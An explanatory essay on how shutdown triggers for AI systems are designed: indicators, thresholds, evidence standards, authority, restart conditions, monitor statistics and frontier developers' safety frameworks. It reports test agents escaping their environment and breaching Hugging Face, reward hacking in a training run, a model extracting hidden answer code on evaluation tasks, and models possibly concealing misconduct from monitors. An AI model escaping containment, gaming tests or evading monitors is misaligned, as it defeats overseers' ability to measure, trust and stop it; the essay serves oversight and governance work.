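# How the conditions for shutting down an AI system are chosen, and who decides

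## What a shutdown trigger consists of

A shutdown trigger is a condition, stated before anything goes wrong, under which someone must stop an AI system or restrict what it does. Newspapers and legislators more often speak of a "kill switch", meaning the equipment or procedure that does the stopping. A switch is of little use until someone has decided when it should be used and who may use it. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would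 be justified. The same questions arise for less powerful software, such as a program that ranks hospital patients or scores welfare claims.

### From an escalator to an AI agent

The emergency button on an escalator is one of the simplest shutdown triggers. The danger is visible, and people need no training to recognise it and no permission to press the button. *Escalator accident*, in The Nightly, quotes a statement from Boston's transit authority that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency.

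The law professor Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that even this stop can fail in two opposite ways. People may not press the button when they should, or they may press it without cause. On 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause is also dangerous, because an emergency stop takes effect at once and can injure people on the stairs. Washington's transit authority once left its buttons unadvertised for fear of pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. Boston ran a publicity campaign after McCluskey's death. When the same escalator caught a second person that summer, the rider ahead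 pressed the button and the victim suffered only a hand injury, as WHDH reported in *new video shows escalator injury at davis square t station* (2026).

Little of this carries over to an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other computer systems instead of only answering questions. For an agent that buys supplies for a company, a developer might run the model that chooses each step, a cloud company might rent out the server where the agent's program carries out those steps, and a dozen suppliers might receive the orders in their own systems. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such an agent: the model, the program's connections to other software, the program's server, the model's servers, the underlying processors, and the electricity supply. Different parties control these places, and halting the agent at only one of them is not enough. If the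 developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the cloud company shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program elsewhere. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. Halting the agent at any of these places also does not recall messages it has already sent or payments it has already made.

The danger is also harder to see. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

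### Seven parts

When bystanders cannot see the hazard and no single button ends it, someone has to write down the stop condition in advance, and a vague condition will leave gaps. A complete trigger has seven parts. The table fills them in for an invented case in which a hospital's emergency department uses a model to rank arriving patients by urgency. All the figures are made up.

| Part | What it settles | The triage model |
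|---|---|---|
| System covered | Which software, in which version and place, the trigger applies to | The ranking model in the emergency department and its link to the waiting list, but not the patient-records system |
| Indicator | What people observe | Patients whom the model ranked as able to wait and who needed intensive care within 24 hours |
| Threshold | The value at which the condition holds | More than 5 such patients in a fortnight, among about 1,000 whom the model ranked as able to wait |
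| Strength of evidence | How sure anyone must be that the value is real | A doctor who did not treat the patient confirms each case from the record; nobody has to show why the model erred |
| Response | What happens to the system | Nurses rank patients by a paper protocol; the model runs on unseen, so that engineers can study its errors |
| Authority | Who orders the response | The senior emergency doctor on duty, without asking management or the supplier |
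| Restart condition | What must be true before normal use resumes, and who decides | The corrected model makes no more than 2 such errors per 1,000 on the past three months' arrivals, and the patient-safety committee agrees |

The threshold, which sets how bad things must be, is easy to confuse with the strength of evidence, which sets how certain people must be that the threshold has been met. A hospital could keep the limit of five patients but make the trigger much harder to meet by requiring proof that the model, and not a nurse's typing error, caused each case, which might take months. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people may have to decide on a stop before they have all the information. If a trigger doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, people will have to argue about it when the system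 may already be causing harm.

The evidence needed to shut down a system can differ from the evidence needed to restart it. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019 on preliminary evidence, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, with a directive that listed the corrective work each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez notes that the grounding order set no date for the fleet's return and did not require the accident investigation to finish first. The return depended on proof that operators had removed the risk through specific, checked repairs.

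California's PAUSE Act, a bill that did not become law, came close to putting all seven parts of a trigger into one provision. It concerned companion chatbots, which are programs built for continuing personal conversation. If a user made a second credible expression of crisis within seventy-two hours, the operator would have had to keep the chatbot from producing any conversation until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange in context and decided what to do. The provision specifies the system, the indicator (expressions of crisis), the threshold (two in seventy-two hours), some standard of evidence ("credible"), the response, the party responsible and a route back to use. The route back is the least developed part, since it leaves the appropriate course of action to the moderator, whom the bill defines as an employee or agent of the operator.

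A shutdown trigger needs a separate line for authority because the party entitled to order a stop often cannot carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a given switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would divide the work similarly. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order and the company would carry it out, and the government would have no direct access to the company's servers.

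### Four questions about any stop

Perez approaches the same ground from the law and asks four questions of any stop, whether of a staircase or of an AI system:

- What can anyone actually stop, at what point, how fast, and with what harm from the stop itself?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection?
- What evidence justifies stopping?
- Whose knowledge counts when people raise the alarm, confirm it or dispute it?

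Shutdown triggers vary a good deal between machines. Halting a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release the halt was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order when it reaches limits that technical standards and operating licences set in advance. On a modern train, a passenger may pull the alarm, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who keeps the train moving or stops it at a safer spot. The decision therefore draws on both the passenger's knowledge and the driver's. With AI agents, the developer, the business using the agent and the infrastructure companies can each stop part of the system, and the regulated firm largely judges for itself whether the evidence justifies a shutdown.

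An episode in June 2026 shows that the four questions are separate. On 9 June Anthropic, a developer of large AI models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, but it had added filters that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The technical ability to stop the models was never in doubt, but the authority to require it was. The order was an export-control measure, and Anthropic argued that the power to block unsafe deployments belonged in a transparent process under statute. The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a demonstrated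 way round the filters, and Anthropic answered that it was narrow and already known and that nobody had shown any harm. Both disagreements raised the question of whose judgement of the model's safety should prevail.

All seven parts except the restart condition fit this scheme. The system covered and the response answer Perez's question about what anyone can stop, and the indicator, threshold and strength of evidence answer the question about justification. The question of whose knowledge counts applies to every part, starting with who does the measuring. In the triage example, it matters a great deal whether the hospital or the supplier counts the misranked patients. No question is specifically about the restart condition, although Perez regards its absence as a serious gap and found no AI law or company policy with a complete account of when operation may resume.

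### What "shutdown" can mean

The response part of a trigger needs care, because people use "shutdown" for at least four different acts.

The smallest shutdown ends one session. The PAUSE Act would have stopped a chatbot for a single user while leaving it running for everyone else. Withdrawing a deployed model cuts off all its users, but the developer keeps the model and can restore access. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and then restored access in stages until 1 July.

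When a developer halts a training run, the model may not yet have any outside users who would notice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview that February, without telling anyone outside the company at the time. It did so after discovering reward hacking, in which a model collects its training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

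The most complete form of shutdown is retiring a system permanently. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission found that the company Everalbum had trained face-recognition software on its users' photographs without proper consent, and ordered it to delete the resulting models along with the data. Outsiders cannot readily check that a model no longer exists, because copying one is quick, so the Commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement.

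A single text can cover several of these acts. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Many measures stop short of a shutdown. Anadolu explains that under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could first direct a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability. This is a graduated response, in which the measures become stricter as the risk becomes more severe. Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, which may range from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting an entire data centre.

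None of these acts is the same as refusing to release a model. Many developers test new models for dangerous abilities and promise to hold back any that fail. Perez finds that the leading developers' published policies work this way. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, is to withhold deployment if the risk is unacceptable, and it contains nothing about models already in use. Before release, no customer depends on the model, a delay mainly affects the developer, and the developer has to show that the model is fit to release. Once people rely on the model, the burden of proof tends to shift to whoever wants to stop it, and stopping it can itself do damage. The same test can serve as both a release check and a shutdown trigger if the developer repeats it each month after release and must withdraw the model if it scores badly. But Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its launch, which suggests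 that a release decision cannot replace a trigger.

### Rules, judgement and two ways of being wrong

Triggers differ in how much they leave to interpretation. A rule-based trigger has conditions specific enough to apply without further judgement. A chemical plant's automatic shutdown system is almost entirely rule-based, closing valves when sensors measure a pressure above a set value. A judgement-based trigger uses general terms, such as "unacceptable risk", that someone must interpret in each case. For instance, a Korean statute lets the heads of government agencies call for an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", which requires someone to decide whether harm is imminent.

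These are two ends of a scale, and most real triggers lie between them. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order if unintended conduct by an AI system had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It would also allow one if a system pursued a goal that its developer never intended. Applying the first condition takes judgement even though it includes numbers, because officials must decide what caused the deaths and whether the conduct was unintended, and reasonable officials could differ on both. The triage trigger is nearer the rule end, though the doctor still uses a little judgement in reading each record.

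Any trigger can be wrong in two ways: it can fire when the system is not dangerous (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is (a missed danger). Even a well-made rule will produce both errors, because chance affects what people observe. If the triage model misranks 2 patients per 1,000 when it is working properly, about one fortnight in sixty will still bring more than five misrankings by bad luck, on the usual statistical assumption that the cases are independent. The doctor on duty will then withdraw a sound model. If a software update triples the true error rate to 6 per 1,000, the count will still be five or fewer in roughly 45 fortnights out of a hundred, and the faulty model will go on ranking patients. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed dangers more common, so where to set it depends on how much harm each error would do.

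In McCluskey's case, the condition for stopping the escalator was visibly met and nobody acted on it, so the death fits neither category. Trained people also fail to act. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a study for the Flight Safety Foundation that Perez cites. A more precise indicator or a lower threshold would not fix this failure to act.

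## Measurable conditions and where to set the threshold

The triage trigger used a count of misranked patients as its indicator. For software already in use, an error rate is the most direct thing to measure, but errors can be counted only once the true outcome is known. A hospital learns within a day whether a patient needed intensive care, whereas a bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default may wait years. In the meantime, engineers can watch for drift, a change in a system's performance after it goes into use. They often look for signs of it in the incoming data. If an emergency department begins to receive far more elderly patients than were in the model's training data, last year's error rate is a poor guide to next month's. A change in the incoming data gives earlier warning than a count of errors, but it is weaker evidence because the model may still perform well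 on the new patients.

Incident counts can pick up harms that nobody thought to measure, if someone reports them. They also grow with use, so a trigger should divide them by the number of users or sessions. Counting doesn't help with the worst harms, because a trigger that waits for even one such incident fires too late. California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, defines catastrophic risk by single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, uses the same definition in its December 2025 safety framework.

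A monitor is a program that reads what a model receives, writes and does, and flags anything suspicious. It can raise an alarm while a session is still running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring the company's frontier models in most settings, including every internal use in which a model operates tools. Monitors work better on models that write out their reasoning, including any plan to cheat. A fall in alarms is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may be behaving better or hiding its conduct better. After evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the research group METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried about future models if they showed much less misconduct. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new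 monitoring at about 20%.

Tests of dangerous capability can come earliest, since a developer can run them before release. The tests xAI listed in December 2025 include questions on practical laboratory work with viruses and 40 professional-level hacking challenges. A high score shows that a model could help someone do harm, but not that anyone will ask for that help or that the safeguards will fail.

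### What NIST asks for

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its item MANAGE 2.4 deals with systems whose performance or outcomes do not fit their intended use. Organisations should have working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" such systems, and the people responsible should know that the task is theirs. The accompanying guidance, NIST's *Manage*, gives five circumstances in which this may be necessary:

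- The system has reached the end of its lifetime.
- The risks that people have found exceed the organisation's tolerance.
- Adequate repairs are beyond the organisation's capacity.
- The repairs it can make do not satisfy the law, standards or accepted norms.
- Monitoring shows an impending risk, and nobody can find or apply a remedy in time.

NIST adds that a departure from intended use does not always increase risk, so it is a reason to investigate but not necessarily to stop.

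The suggested actions for MANAGE 2.4 cover most parts of a complete trigger. They include regularly reviewing the incident thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, planning for backups, preserving evidence, looking for the root cause and setting criteria for returning updated components to service. The guidance gives no threshold values, so a hospital that follows it has to set its own based on its risk tolerance. NIST expects that tolerance to reflect industry practice, the organisation's values and legal requirements. NIST is currently updating the framework.

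### Deriving a threshold from two costs

One way to set the threshold is to compare the expected loss from stopping the system with the expected loss from letting it run. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, given the evidence so far, *C* the loss from a needless stop, and *L* the loss from a missed danger. Assume for now that a stop prevents all of *L*.

If the operator stops the system, the stop turns out to be needless with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the operator lets the system run, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

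*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

With *C* at $10 million and *L* at $1 billion, the threshold is 10/1,010, or 0.99%. An operator who accepts those figures should stop a system even if it is almost 99% likely to be safe, because a missed danger costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm.

The threshold rises if a stop comes too late to prevent the whole loss, for instance because an agent has already sent orders and payments. If stopping averts only half of the loss, *L* in the formula halves and the threshold becomes about 2%. A cheaper response lowers the threshold. If suspending one feature would prevent the same loss for only $1 million, it would be worthwhile once the probability reached 0.1%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a mild measure well before it justifies a shutdown, which is the argument for a graduated response.

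To use the formula, an operator must convert an alarm into a probability that the session is dangerous. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, on a service where 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million sessions, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are safe. The monitor flags 90 of the dangerous sessions and 9,999 of the safe ones, so only 90 of the 10,089 flagged sessions, or 0.89%, are dangerous. This is just below the 0.99% threshold, so a single alarm would not shut the system down.

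If a second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both alarms would go off in 81 of the dangerous sessions and about 100 of the safe ones. A session with two alarms would then have about a 45% chance of being dangerous, far above the threshold. Much of this gain depends on the mistakes being independent, and two monitors that run on the same underlying model will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would be only 1.6%, and a second monitor that copied the first would add nothing.

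Raising the monitor's catch rate helps little. Even if it flagged every dangerous session, the chance that a flagged session is dangerous would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%, about equal to the threshold. Halving the share of safe sessions it flags would raise that chance from 0.89% to about 1.8%. When danger is this rare, nearly all alarms come from safe sessions, so a developer who wants alarms that people can act on should start by reducing false alarms.

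### When the costs are in dispute

Nobody knows *C* or *L* exactly, and the parties often have reasons to disagree about them. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two. If *C* is $10 million, someone who puts *L* at $100 million gets a threshold of 9.1%, and someone who puts it at $10 billion gets 0.1%. The session with two alarms, at 45%, exceeds both thresholds, so both people can agree to stop the system while still disagreeing about *L*. The session with one alarm, at 0.89%, falls between the thresholds, so the decision depends on whose estimate of *L* is used.

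It therefore helps to calculate two thresholds, one for the highest value that anyone seriously defends and one for the lowest, before trying to agree on a single value. The operator stops the system at once if a reading is above the higher threshold and lets it keep running if the reading is below the lower one. Between the two, the operator can order further checks or take a milder measure. If most real cases fall between the thresholds, the parties will still have to settle the dispute over the value.

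Part of the disagreement arises because a developer bears much of the cost of a stop through lost sales, while the harm from a missed danger may fall mostly on strangers. If the developer expects to pay only 5% of a $1 billion loss, its own threshold is about 17% instead of 1%. Customers may also strongly want to avoid needless stops, and for a hospital *C* includes any harm to patients while the system is down. The formula also requires both costs to be in the same unit, and putting a price on a death or on unequal treatment is a moral decision.

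The probability of danger is also open to dispute. The alarm example assumed that 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous. If the true share were 1 in 1,000, the chance of danger after a single alarm would be 8.3%, and if it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 0.09%. When a kind of accident has never happened, there are no past cases from which to calculate the share. Two people who agree on how good the monitor is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do can therefore still disagree about whether its alarm justifies a shutdown.

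### Repeated checks

The formula covers a single decision, but people check a running system repeatedly, and each check can produce a false alarm. Suppose a team tests a safe system every week, with a test that wrongly indicates danger 5% of the time. The probability that the system passes all 52 checks is 0.95^52, or about 7%, so there is about a 93% chance that the trigger fires at least once in a year even though the system is safe. The triage trigger gives a false alarm in only about one fortnight in sixty, but over a year the hospital would still have about a 35% chance of withdrawing a sound model.

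To bring the yearly figure down to 5%, the team would need a weekly false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which would make the test less sensitive. Suppose the indicator's weekly values follow a normal distribution, and a fault shifts them by two and a half standard deviations. The original test would have an 80% chance of detecting the fault in any given week, and the stricter test would have a 28% chance. Over four weeks, the stricter test's chance of detecting it would rise to roughly 73%, so the main drawback is delay. Delay matters less when harm builds up slowly than when one bad week could do most of the damage.

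Drug trials have the same problem. A monitoring committee checks the results during the trial so that patients don't keep receiving a treatment that is clearly worse. The usual standard is to accept a difference between treatments as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If the committee applied this standard at each of five reviews, it would wrongly find a difference between two equally good treatments in about 14% of trials.

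Statisticians correct for this with stopping boundaries, which set how large a difference must be at each planned look to stop the trial. The boundaries keep the chance of a false finding across all the looks at 5%. Stuart Pocock's design uses the same boundary every time; with five looks, it requires a result that chance would produce less than about 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design makes early stopping very hard. At the first of five looks, it requires a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, but by the last look the standard is close to the ordinary 5%. The committee sets the boundary before anyone has seen data, so it cannot keep adding looks until it gets the result it hoped for.

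The operator of an AI system cannot copy these boundaries directly. A deployed system may run indefinitely, so unlike a trial, it has no fixed number of checks over which to spread the 5%. The operator can instead decide how often a false alarm is tolerable, as factories do in quality control. A 5% chance of a false alarm at each weekly check produces one about every 20 weeks on average, and a 0.1% chance produces one about every 19 years. Very strict early boundaries also suit a trial that might stop because a drug appears to work. Shutting down an AI system is more like stopping a trial because of signs of harm, for which trial committees often accept weaker evidence.

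### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers of frontier models have to set thresholds for disasters that have not happened, so they have no error counts to test them against. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two main kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage.

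Other industries put numbers on acceptable risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Engineers calculate the aviation rate from the failure rates of parts and the ways parts fail together, because it is too low to confirm by observing flights. Developers have no comparable record for AI models, and Koessler and colleagues consider the unreliability of risk estimates the main objection to relying on risk thresholds.

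Their argument for risk thresholds is that risk is what people actually care about. A stated limit makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an attractive model ready, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. It can also direct safety spending to where it reduces risk most, and it leaves developers free to replace safeguards as better ones appear. Capability is only a proxy for risk, since a highly capable model behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one that anybody can download. But risk estimates are unreliable, and a risk threshold also gives a company a reason to make them artificially low.

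Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. In an invented example, a regulator will accept at most one additional successful attack in 1,000 years because of a model. Analysts believe that five groups a year attempt such an attack with the model's help, so the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 5,000. Experts then have to judge which tests to use and what level of performance on them would indicate that much help. That level becomes the capability threshold. If the analysts later decide that 50 groups a year are trying, the permissible increase drops to 1 in 50,000, and the capability threshold should be lowered too.

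Since each step in this chain is uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would let the risk threshold inform the result but not determine it. They recommend using the amount of computing used in training only as a first filter for models that need a closer look, because it is easy to measure, even early in development, but is a poor guide to danger. The EU's AI Act uses such a filter, set at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

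### Tripwire capabilities

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses which capabilities should have a threshold. A tripwire capability is one that could pose a serious risk of catastrophe and should therefore trigger strong, possibly burdensome safeguards. It is the condition in an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay development or release if necessary.

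Karnofsky wants a tripwire to be a capability that models might acquire fairly soon and that could plausibly lead to harm. The potential damage must be very large, by which he means a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to build, because a developer can adopt an easy one as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without an elaborate commitment. AI-assisted fraud might not meet the damage criterion, since banks might respond to the first wave by improving their detection, which would limit the eventual loss.

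His six candidates are the abilities to:

- advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- help a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- make professional persuasion dramatically more effective for each dollar spent
- greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
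- automate or dramatically accelerate research on AI itself

Each description must also be specific enough to guide what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the first candidate, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. This is slow and expensive, so developers would normally start with cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails one of these probably lacks the dangerous capability. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has it, because answering questions about pathogens is much easier than guiding someone through the laboratory work. If a model performs well even on the limit eval, no practical test is left that could provide reassurance, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger.

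OpenAI applied a similar standard to its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, it had gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold was the same on both dates, but the August announcement required much weaker evidence. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard, but it specifies no probability, and a strict reader could say that nobody can ever rule anything out.

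### What developers' safety frameworks state

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve published frameworks and lists capability thresholds among their common elements. The thresholds are mostly stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one of the more exact ones, for AI that improves AI. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the condition is an improvement as large as a new model generation, in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could roughly check this. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

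Some developers use more than one level, so they have time to prepare before a model reaches the most serious one. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a "critical capability level", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) separates "yellow lines", which are early warnings, from "red lines", which are intolerable.

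In December 2025 xAI had two numerical criteria for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

The thresholds were clear but lenient. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions would pass, yet someone who asked it 20 such questions would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, if each question independently had a 4% chance of being answered. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that meeting the criteria gives little evidence of safety. It also points out that xAI played down one model's MASK results on the grounds that people would mainly use the model for coding, although the criterion contained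 no such exception.

The version in force since 30 June 2026, xAI (2026), contains neither number. The company now considers risk tiers, safety margins and the reliability of its tests, and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. The old criteria were weak, but a single test result could show that a model had failed them, which is not possible under the new approach. The word "may" also leaves xAI free not to act.

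In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so part of the shortfall was avoidable.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative danger thresholds, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None stated its tolerance for harm as a combination of probability and severity, as a risk threshold requires. None scored above 10% for measurable limits on how often safeguards may fail, although xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks like one.

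Commitments to stop were also weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% for committing to halt development when safeguards prove inadequate, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level but did not address withdrawing models already in use. Seven companies scored 10% or less for specifying how often they test. Naver, a Korean company, was an exception, with tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Without a schedule, outsiders cannot tell how long a dangerous change might go unnoticed.

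These scores measure what companies put in writing, which may be better or worse than what they do. The criteria are deliberately demanding for a young industry. The assessors disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which placed third. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers safety practices more broadly, again ranked Anthropic first and moved xAI from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade.

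### When one indicator gives three values

Even an exact threshold can leave the outcome open if the measurement depends on a choice that nobody has made in advance. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Suppose that a developer had promised to stop at a horizon of 40 hours:

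| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would an imagined 40-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

One reason to score a cheating attempt as a failure is that the model has not shown it can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and finding a hidden answer is itself a skill that could be dangerous. Excluding these attempts avoids the question, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

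METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and no scoring method can correct for that.

Anyone who writes a 40-hour trigger therefore has to specify how to score cheating, what to do if too few valid results remain, and whether the central estimate or one end of the interval has to reach 40 hours. Under both methods for which METR gives an interval, the upper end reaches 40 hours and the lower end does not, so the choice of end decides whether the trigger is met. The earlier cost formula supports using the upper end. When the upper end is exactly 40 hours, a 95% interval, read loosely, leaves a 2.5% chance that the true horizon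 is longer. If a horizon beyond 40 hours really were dangerous, that chance would already exceed the 0.99% at which the formula supports stopping.

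## Moral standards as grounds for shutdown

The cost formula weighs every harm against what would be lost by stopping the system. But people who believe that a welfare office must not discriminate, or that a chatbot must not make sexual images of strangers, usually want a system that violates this standard stopped even if it is useful and rarely fails. To act on that belief, someone has to turn it into a condition that other people can recognise when it occurs. The three common ways of doing this each lose part of the original standard.

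### Prohibitions, measures and general standards

An absolute prohibition forbids a use whatever its benefits. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An inspector who finds a call centre using software to detect anger in its employees' voices does not have to weigh the firm's interests against theirs. But the ban does not fully match the reason for it, which is partly the employer's power over the worker. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so an employer who runs similar software on staff emails may intrude just as much without breaking it. The ban also applies to systems that the employees themselves would like to keep.

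A measure replaces a moral value with a number. An operator who cares about equal treatment might compare how often a system wrongly accuses men and women, and shut it down when the gap exceeds a set limit. Unlike a prohibition, a measure allows for degrees, but it leaves out whatever nobody counts. The operator can also close the gap by making the system wrongly accuse more people in the group it had treated better, which avoids a shutdown without improving anyone's treatment.

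The remaining option is to keep the standard general and let a person or a court apply it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague did this with SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined people's records to look for possible benefit and tax fraud. The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government stopped using it. This method stays closest to the original standard because a court can consider everything that matters about a case, but it is slower and less predictable. The SyRI legislation had been in force for six years before the ruling, and no official could have calculated the outcome beforehand. The EU duty to suspend a system that threatens fundamental rights also depends on judgement.

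### Why measures of fairness conflict

With fairness, the loss from choosing a measure can be proved. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) did so in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, for systems that flag people as likely to do something, such as commit another crime. Her result connects four quantities, each calculated separately for each group of people:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who are true cases, meaning that they really do the thing predicted.
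- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged correctly.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of true cases that the system missed.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who are not true cases but whom the system flagged anyway.

The four always satisfy

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. The system correctly flags a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, so multiplying the two gives the fraction of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the fraction who are not true cases, gives the false positive rate.

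Suppose that a system has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 210 |
| People wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
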